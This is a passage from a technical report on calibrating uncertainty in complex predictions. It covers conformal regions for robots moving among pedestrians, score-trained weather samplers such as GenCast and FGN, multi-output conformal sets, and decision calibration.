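All the methods so far assume that the robot's movements do not change what people do. Lindemann and colleagues state this assumption and consider it roughly true for a car that drives conservatively. But pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one, so errors recorded around the slow car are weak evidence about errors around the fast one.

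Caution can cause the same problem. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) describe a robot that collects calibration data while planning without safety margins. When it adds the calibrated margins, it keeps a greater distance, people respond differently, and the prediction errors it measured earlier no longer apply. They propose recalibrating under the new behaviour and repeating this until the margin's radius stops changing. The radius is sure to settle if changing it by 1 metre always changes the next radius by less than 1 metre. In simulations with two or three agents, success rates were up to 9.6% better than with other conformal methods. But the safety guarantee they seek applies to the settled radius, and the robot has to move among people before reaching it.

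Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for safety in every round. Their next radius is

r_next = q + β · (largest change in the robot's controls),

where q is the radius measured under the current plan and β limits how far other people's paths can shift for each unit of change. The formula is circular, since the new plan depends on the new radius. To solve it, they assume that the plan changes at most in proportion to the radius. This gives a combined factor κ, and when q is smaller than the current radius r,

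r_next = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

A quadcopter simulation started with a deliberately large radius of 8 metres, and the measured q was 1.31 metres. With κ = 0.6, the next radius was 3.82 metres, and after five rounds it was about 1 metre.

In their simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the predictor ignored the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. Regions calibrated only once had a radius of about 0.54 metres, and their coverage fell to nearly zero, against a target of 90%. Recalibrating in every round without the allowance for changes in the plan also gave near-zero coverage at first, though coverage later recovered. With the allowance, the radius settled at about 0.78 metres and coverage stayed on target.

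The quadcopter test is less informative because the other quadcopters had been trained to avoid collisions, so none occurred with any method. The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below 1/3, so it does not explain why the radius settled with κ = 0.6.

The main weakness of this approach is its assumption that people's paths change smoothly with the robot's plan. If a car slows slightly, a pedestrian at the kerb may step out and, a few seconds later, be several metres from where they would otherwise have stood. Covering such a jump would take a very large β, and the update rule works only if κ is below 1. Measuring q also requires running each new plan many times (1,000 in the car simulation), which is easier for a shuttle on a fixed route than for a car in unfamiliar streets.

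*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) moves the repetition into a simulator. Before acting, the robot makes a plan, simulates how the crowd would react to it, measures the predictor's errors in those simulations and plans again with radii based on those errors. The table shows the results for 100 crossings of a ten-person crowd. The permitted error was 5% at each of five future times, so coverage for each person across all five had to be at least 75%.

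| How the regions were sized | Coverage | Goal reached without collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, from crowds without a robot | 85% | 99% | 11.4 s |
| Continually, from recent errors | 91% | 98% | 11.7 s |
| From simulated reactions to the plan | 93% | 98% | 11.1 s |

Simulating reactions gave the best coverage and the shortest time, but no fewer collisions. The comparison favours the method because the same model of human movement, ORCA, controlled both the robot's internal simulations and the crowd in the test. Huang and colleagues expect real people to be harder to anticipate. Their formal guarantee for the whole crowd also provides no assurance in this setting, because adding up a 5% error for each of ten people at each of five moments gives an upper limit of 250% on the chance of failure.

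Adaptive conformal prediction, in the second row of the table, needs no model of how people react. It enlarges the next regions after a miss and shrinks them slightly after a success. With a target error of 5%, the adjustment after one miss offsets the adjustments after 19 successes, so about 5% of regions fail over a long run. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses such regions to restrict a robot's actions among pedestrians.

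Cleaveland and colleagues object that a long-run average is too weak a guarantee for self-driving cars. A car could reach the required average with predictions that are right on every empty street but wrong at most busy crossings. Huang and colleagues add that the method needs a long warm-up. When their robot replanned at every step, adaptive regions reached 96% coverage, but the robot made large detours and took 13.0 seconds, compared with 11.3 seconds with simulated reactions. Adaptive regions are still useful when behaviour drifts slowly, because fixed regions would stay wrong indefinitely.

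Another option is to make the prediction depend on the robot's plan. *CARE* (2026), which deals with robots that carry loads under human guidance, describes several predictors that do this. It adds that the robot must then execute the same command it used to predict the human's response. If a safety filter later changes that command, the prediction is for a movement the robot does not make.

### Separate regions for separate options

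A single circular region works badly when a road user has distinct options. The car at the fork is expected to end up 5 metres left or right of the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in each direction. One circle around the average position needs a radius of about 5.8 metres to contain the car 95% of the time, which gives it an area of more than 100 square metres. Two circles with a radius of 1.2 metres, one around each likely end point, also contain the car 95% of the time, but their total area is 9 square metres. A planner that used the large circle would treat the empty space in the middle as blocked.

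Conformal prediction can calibrate separate regions just as easily. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) describes a method for locating points on medical scans. The method draws several samples from a model and puts a ball around each. The score of a past case can be the distance from the true point to the nearest sample. The coverage guarantee holds even if the samples miss an option, but the balls then have to be large enough to reach it.

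*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) trains a network to directly output one region per option. Each region is a zonotope, a flat-sided shape whose opposite sides are parallel. All the methods it compared reached about 90% coverage. On three pedestrian scenes, its regions had a volume 10^6.5 to 10^9.5 times smaller than that of a single box. These factors are so large because each region covers a whole path with 24 coordinates, and making a region 2.5 times narrower in every coordinate makes its volume about 3.5 billion times smaller. On one scene, HOTEL, an ordinary mixture model produced even smaller regions.

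Even smaller regions can leave a planner without a route. If a pedestrian may either cross or wait, a planner that must avoid both regions for the next five seconds may find no path, even though the pedestrian's choice will be clear within one second. A contingency planner chooses a shared first movement, such as slowing down, and a separate continuation for each option. The shared movement must be safe for every option, but each continuation must be safe only for its own. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) does this with a mixture of Gaussians, in which each component represents one predicted path.

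Sometimes no plan satisfies the constraints, and the safety proofs do not cover that case. Huang and colleagues let the robot continue with its last acceptable plan, but that plan's guarantee lasts only as long as the forecast it was based on, which was 1.25 seconds in their tests. Stopping instead is often a good choice for a slow robot in a corridor, but it is less safe for a car halfway through a left turn, as the Cruise crash of June 2022 showed.

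## Attempts at one method for every kind of output

Most of the regions in the previous section suit positions on the ground, and a tumour or a road network would need other shapes. The National Academies committee asked instead for general ways to represent and calibrate uncertainty over any complex prediction. Judging by the cases so far, a general method would have to do four things:

- represent several modes, and rule out outcomes that break hard limits
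- be calibrated for the whole object, including how its parts go together
- stay affordable when a prediction has millions of parts
- answer the questions decision-makers ask, such as the chance that two escape routes flood at once.

Researchers have tried three broad approaches: training a network to sample complete outcomes by minimising a score, building conformal prediction sets around any model's output, and calibrating forecasts for the decisions that depend on them.

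### Training a network on the score itself

A proper scoring rule usually grades a finished forecast, but a network can also learn by minimising one. *UQ-SHRED* (Gao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to minimise the energy score and so reconstruct a whole field, such as sea surface temperature, from a few sensors.

1. The program adds random numbers to the sensor readings and runs the network to get a complete field ŷ₁.
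2. It runs the same network on the same readings with new random numbers, which gives a second field ŷ₂.
3. It compares both with the true field y and adjusts the network to reduce ½(‖ŷ₁ − y‖ + ‖ŷ₂ − y‖) − ½‖ŷ₁ − ŷ₂‖.

The first term lowers the loss when both fields are close to the truth, and the second lowers it when they differ from each other. The car at the fork, for example, ends up 5 metres to the left or right. A network that always predicts the middle, or always the left branch, has an average loss of 5. One that picks each branch half the time has an average loss of 2.5, so training favours two modes over one.

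This approach needs no formula for the density, and each sample takes one pass through the network instead of the many that diffusion requires. Gao and colleagues applied it to sea temperatures, turbulent flow, brain activity, solar activity and propulsion. They also proved that the network with the lowest expected loss reproduces the true distribution, as long as some setting of the network can represent it. The proof does not cover how close a network gets with limited data.

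### Weather as the largest trial

Weather forecasters have tried samplers on predictions far larger than a tumour mask or a street scene. They traditionally run a physical simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions. The leading example is ENS, a set of 50 such forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) presented the first machine-learning model to clearly beat ENS. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, so it learned by removing noise rather than by minimising a score. It takes the two latest states of the atmosphere and generates the state 12 hours later, and it does this 30 times to cover 15 days. It was trained on 40 years of reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model. In tests on 2019 weather, GenCast had a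 significantly better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. A 15-day forecast took about 8 minutes on a single chip.

Its successor, FGN, does learn from a score. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained it to minimise the CRPS, computed separately at each location and then averaged, so the loss for a single forecast step includes no comparison between places. Each step contains 87 million numbers, covering 84 quantities at about a million grid points. All the randomness in a step comes from 32 normal random numbers, which the program feeds into layers throughout the network.

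Alet and colleagues then tested FGN on quantities that depend on several outputs at once.

| What the CRPS measures | Average improvement over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Single quantities at single locations | 6.5% |
| Averages over regions 120 to 3,828 km across | 8.7% |
| Highest values in those regions | 7.5% |
| Wind speed, from its two components | 4.8% |
| Thickness of a layer of air, from the heights of its top and bottom | 7.8% |

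FGN also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones three days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did two days ahead. It produced a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast, even though its 6-hour time steps are half as long as GenCast's.

Part of this gain comes from size, since FGN combines four networks that are each about three times as large as GenCast. Its last stage of training also feeds the network's own forecasts back in, for up to eight steps. Scores at later steps then depend on whether the earlier fields were coherent, so this stage indirectly trains the network on joint structure. To remove both advantages, Alet and colleagues trained a single network of GenCast's size on one step at a time. It still beat GenCast on more than 90% of single-location targets, by 2.7% on average, and generally did better on the joint tests too.

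Regional scores are an imperfect test of joint structure, because a forecast that predicts temperature better at every location will usually predict the regional average better too. The forecasts' power spectra, which show how much the weather varies at each spatial scale, are more direct evidence. They mostly matched the spectra of the real atmosphere, whereas errors that were independent between locations would have added far too much fine-scale variation.

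Forecasters already rely on models of this family. Meszaros reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that the US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025. In October 2026, the model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards the western Florida Panhandle when conventional models first pointed to Louisiana, though one storm is little evidence of whether its probabilities are right. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announced a newer model in September. According to *WeatherNext 3*, it gives hourly forecasts and can predict temperature and humidity at any location, including places between grid points.

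### Why scores at single locations can be enough

Alet and colleagues point out that good scores at single locations do not guarantee a good joint forecast, because a separate model for each location could minimise every score and still capture no correlation between locations. They suspect that FGN captures correlation anyway because 32 shared numbers cannot produce independent errors in 87 million places, and because the network applies the same learned weights everywhere. Under those constraints, modelling the dependence between locations may be the easiest way to forecast each one well.

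The constraints affect which joint forecast the network produces when several have the same CRPS. Suppose two neighbouring towns are each equally likely to be warm or cold tomorrow, and the network has one random number z. It could make both towns warm when z is positive, or make the first warm when z is positive and the second warm when z is negative. Each town has a 50% chance of warmth either way, so the CRPS is identical. A network that applies the same weights to similar inputs will tend to predict the same weather for both towns, which is right if one mass of air will cover both.

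The dependence therefore comes from the architecture. This suits weather, because neighbouring places mostly vary together. At the narrow crossing, where one car goes exactly when the other waits, the same tendency could lead a model to predict that both enter at once. Something else would have to make a driving model learn that only one car can go at a time.

FGN's constraints have drawbacks even in weather forecasting. Some humidity forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal mesh, and Alet and colleagues suggest that using slightly more than 32 random numbers might remove them. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) notes that models trained on CRPS tend to produce too little fine detail, and adds a loss term that compares the forecast with the truth at each spatial frequency. For weather stations in the French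 Alps, *STIPP* (2026) instead uses the energy score across time steps, though it acknowledges growing evidence that single-location training works for global weather.

### A joint score is no guarantee either

An obvious remedy is to train on a score for the whole field. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) tried this in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, using a low-resolution version of ECMWF's machine-learned model. They trained it on the CRPS, on an energy score for the whole globe, and on a local energy score that compares each grid point and its 16 nearest neighbours with the truth. They added a small global term to the local score because a purely local score can miss errors in how distant points depend on each other.

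All three were about equally accurate outside the tropics. In the tropics, the local score did best and the global score did somewhat worse than the other two. In another experiment, with smaller models, the CRPS and the global energy score gave poor control over fine-scale variation. This fits the traffic tests, where the energy score responded weakly to wrong correlations.

Scoring each spatial scale separately helped. The weight that Lang and colleagues gave to each scale and variable mattered at least as much as the scoring rule. They set those weights roughly, based on the typical size of variations in the data, so a general training method still needed someone who knew which features of the atmosphere vary at which scale.

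Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, found a more serious failure. They trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, 2 to 12 weeks ahead, and drew 500 samples per forecast. The model beat random draws from past years at every forecast length on CRPS, averaged over the stations. It was worse than those draws at every length on the variogram score, which compares differences between stations, but the energy score did not reveal this problem.

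This model had learned to generate all eight stations together, so training on single locations cannot be the cause. Lack of data did not seem to be the cause either. Howard and Barnes repeated the experiment on Lorenz-96, a standard set of equations that behaves like a very simple atmosphere, using the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years of weather as training data. For forecasts 5 and 10 days ahead, the gap between the two scores did not close with more data.

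They then compared several ways of making an ensemble to predict Lorenz-96 five days ahead. They used both scores to measure each ensemble's skill, which is its improvement over random draws. A low ratio of the two skills means that the ensemble did worse on differences between locations than on single locations.

| Ensemble | Variogram skill divided by CRPS skill |
|---|---|
| True equations, tiny errors in the starting state | 1.02 |
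| True equations, same spread as the diffusion model | 0.91 |
| Diffusion model | 0.75 |
| Network that makes a single forecast, run from varied starting states | 0.42–0.58 |

Howard and Barnes conclude that the fault lies in learned models rather than in ensembles generally. But the physical ensemble had an advantage that no real weather model has, because it used the exact equations that generated the truth. Errors in each station's average and spread also affect the variogram score, so wrong correlations may not explain the whole deficit. Even so, the result is a strong reason to check a sampler's joint structure directly, whatever its training objective.

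### Conformal sets for any output

Split conformal prediction already looks like a general method, because it only needs a rule that scores how badly an outcome fits a prediction, and the outcome can be a mask, a path or a table of speeds. The difficulty is finding a rule that gives useful prediction sets.

Zhendong Wang and colleagues proposed a rule in 2022 that works with any sampler. As with the landmarks on medical scans, the score of an outcome y is its distance to the nearest of the samples ỹ₁, …, ỹ_L:

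s(x, y) = min_l ‖y − ỹ_l‖.

The balls around the samples can form separate clusters for separate modes, but they all have the same radius, whether the input is easy or hard. Suppose half of all cases are easy, with the distance from the truth to the nearest sample spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, and half are hard, with that distance spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres. A radius of 8 metres gives 90% coverage overall, but it covers 100% of the easy cases and only 80% of the hard ones.

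*A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (Dheur, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) corrects this with a second batch of samples from the same model. The true outcome's score is the share of the second batch that lies at least as close to the first batch as the true outcome does. If the model's samples are realistic, the radius in the example becomes 0.9 metres for easy cases and 9 metres for hard ones, and both groups get 90% coverage.

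Another natural rule is to include every outcome whose predicted density exceeds a fixed threshold. This gives the smallest sets on average, but it can give the most uncertain cases an empty set. Suppose the forecasts are correct bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1 in 19 cases out of 20 and of 10 in the remaining one. The threshold for 90% coverage is then 0.061, which is higher than the wide curve's peak of 0.040.

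*Multivariate Conformal Prediction via Conformalized Gaussian Scoring* (Braun, Berta and colleagues, 2025) avoids empty sets by using the Mahalanobis distance. A network predicts a mean and a full covariance matrix for each input, and conformal calibration sets the size of the resulting ellipse. Overall coverage is valid even if the errors are not Gaussian. The Gaussian form also lets users shrink the set when they learn part of the answer, such as the speed on a neighbouring road, or convert it into a set for the difference between two outputs. But an ellipse is a single connected region, so it covers the gap between two modes.

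Errors in several dimensions have no natural order, so it is unclear which 10% are the most extreme. In 2025, Klein and colleagues, and separately Thurin and colleagues, used optimal transport to create an order. The method pairs past errors with points spread through a ball so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. It then ranks each error by its partner's distance from the centre of the ball. The resulting sets can follow the shape of the errors more closely than an ellipse, but Braun and colleagues object that the shape is the same for every input.

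When labels form a hierarchy, a prediction set can use a few broad categories to stand for all the labels beneath them. If a photograph might show any of thirty breeds of dog, the single word "dog" is more useful than a list of thirty names. Botong Zhang, Shuo Li and Osbert Bastani developed conformal sets of this kind in 2024. An inner and an outer mask for a polyp similarly represent many possible outlines. If 100 pixels lie between the two masks, the pair represents 2¹⁰⁰ outlines, most of them scattered patterns of pixels that no polyp would have.

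### The comparison of nine methods

Dheur and colleagues compared nine conformal methods on 13 datasets with 2 to 16 outputs each. All nine reached the target coverage on average, so the useful comparison is how evenly they covered different inputs. Two variants of the sample-based sets had uneven coverage and are not in the table.

| How the method builds its set | Can separate two modes | Coverage across different inputs | Draws samples for each case |
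|---|---|---|---|
| An interval for each output (two methods) | No | Middling | No |
| Outcomes above a fixed density | Yes | Uneven | No |
| Outcomes above a density that varies with the input | Yes | Good | Yes |
| Equal balls around samples | Yes | Uneven | Yes |
| Balls whose radius varies with the input | Yes | Good | Yes |
| A ball of random numbers, mapped to outcomes by the network | No | Good | No |

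The sampling methods typically took 100 to 200 times as long as the others. The last method in the table is much faster because it runs the network backwards, from the true outcome to the random numbers that would have produced it. This requires an invertible network, which rules out most samplers in this report. No single method in the table is fast, separates modes and covers different inputs evenly.

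The fixed-density rule had the smallest average sets, but its coverage was among the least even. Braun and colleagues warn against ranking methods by set size alone, because a method can keep its sets small by failing on the hardest cases and covering the easy ones too often.

### What no set can promise

A doctor would like a 90% chance of coverage for the individual patient, not just on average over all patients. Braun and colleagues note that researchers have proved that no method can guarantee this without further assumptions about the data.

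This is because some kinds of patient will be missing from any calibration sample. Suppose one patient in a million has an unusual anatomy. A sample of 1,000 patients has a 99.9% chance of including none of them, so the calibration data almost never contain information about their outcomes. To guarantee 90% coverage for them under every possible distribution, the procedure would have to include almost every outcome. The same argument applies to everyone, because an exact combination of scan and medical history practically never occurs twice. A procedure could meet the guarantee by returning all possible outcomes 90% of the time and nothing otherwise, but that would be useless.

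The methods with good coverage in the table rely on the model instead. Dheur and colleagues proved that these methods' coverage approaches the target for each input if the model's distribution is correct and the calibration data grow without limit. Two of the methods also need ever more samples. Assuming that the model is correct is a strong assumption, and conformal prediction was supposed to make it unnecessary. An engineer can still secure coverage for a few chosen groups, but each group needs its own calibration cases.

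A valid set can also be too large to use, and more outputs make this worse. For example, a prediction might have 3,072 independent, normally distributed parts, the number of values in each small colour image that Dheur and colleagues used in an extra test. A single ball around the mean then needs a radius of about 56 standard deviations to contain the truth 90% of the time. Balls around 100 samples from a perfect model need a radius of about 77, because in so many dimensions even the nearest sample is far away. Each of these balls has a vastly larger volume than the single one. Real images have more structure, but this helps only if the distance between outcomes accounts for it.

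### Calibrating for the decision

Many decisions depend on only a small part of a complex prediction. Whether to prepare for a heatwave, for example, depends on the probability of extreme heat, the cost of preparing and the cost of being caught unprepared. If preparing costs 1 unit and being caught unprepared costs 20, preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 5%. On a scale from 0 (knowing only the usual climate) to 1 (having a perfect forecast), Price and colleagues found that GenCast was worth 1.9 times as much as ENS to such a user one day ahead.

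In 2021, Shengjia Zhao and colleagues turned this idea into a standard they called decision calibration, which applies to forecasts of several classes. Across all the cases in which a forecast leads a decision-maker to choose a particular action, the average predicted probability of each class must equal how often that class occurs. The decision-maker can then correctly predict the average loss.

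This is weaker than full calibration, and a forecast can meet it for one decision and fail it for another. Suppose a model gives half of its patients a 60% chance of cancer and the other half 90%, when the true figures are 70% and 80%. If a drug is worthwhile above 50%, everyone receives it, and the average forecast of 75% is correct. But if an operation is worthwhile only above 85%, the second group receives it, and it does them more harm than good because their true chance is 80%.

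Zhao and colleagues dealt with this objection by calibrating at once for all decisions with up to a fixed number of actions. The number of cases needed grows polynomially with the numbers of actions and classes, whereas for full calibration it grows exponentially with the number of classes. The method led to better decisions than existing methods on photographs of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images.

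For a structured prediction, however, every complete outcome is a class. Ten boundary segments have 1,024 possible outcomes, and a scan with 7.1 million voxels has 2 to the power of 7.1 million. An engineer would have to calibrate a few summaries rather than every outcome, such as the tumour's volume and whether it touches the bladder. If a surgeon later asks about the bowel, the engineer has to define and calibrate another summary.

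Decision-based conformal sets have the same limitation. The sets that Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues proved best for a cautious decision-maker depend on the payoff of each action in each outcome. If a hospital gets a new treatment, the payoffs change and so do the best sets.

### General methods or one for each field

The table sets the three approaches against the four demands.

| Demand | Sampler trained on a score | Conformal sets | Decision calibration |
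|---|---|---|---|
| Several modes | Yes | If the set can split | As good as the forecast it adjusts |
| Hard limits | Only if engineers build them in | Users can remove impossible outcomes without losing coverage | As good as the forecast it adjusts |
| Calibration of the whole | No guarantee with limited data | Average coverage, for exchangeable data | Only for the chosen decisions |
| Millions of parts | Works for global weather | Cheap with a simple score, but the sets may be huge | Only through a few summaries |
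| Decision-makers' questions | Any that samples can answer, so rarely those about very rare events | The worst outcome in the set | The decisions chosen in advance |

Conformal prediction comes closest to the general calibration method that the committee wanted, since the same few steps work for a tumour, a road network or a street scene. But it adjusts the size of a set without correcting the probabilities inside it, so a 90% set can be valid even if the model gives the wrong odds for a left or right turn. A recalibrated joint distribution with a density and a conformal guarantee, which Dheur and colleagues list as future work, would come much closer to what the committee wanted.

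There are also reasons to build a separate method for each field. Specialists often know things that a general method would have to learn from data, and many fields have little data. FGN was trained on about 64,000 states of the global atmosphere, while the radiotherapy study by Todd and colleagues had 55 scans. A statistical model of heart shapes or the equations of vehicle motion can rule out impossible outcomes from the start. Specialists also know which mistakes matter. The usual distance between two masks weights every voxel equally, but errors in a few voxels beside the spinal cord may matter more than errors in a hundred elsewhere.

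The drawback of separate methods is that researchers in each field have to discover the same faults for themselves. Scores based on overall distance failed to reveal concentric contours in radiotherapy and wrong correlations at tide gauges, a weakness forecasters had known about for years. Researchers also borrow good ideas from other fields, such as low-rank Gaussians and diffusion models.

The evidence favours sharing the training and calibration procedures but letting each field choose how to measure the distance between outcomes, which hard limits to impose and which decisions to support. This falls short of what the committee asked for, because an engineer who moved from tumours to traffic would still have to make those three choices again and test the joint forecast on new data.
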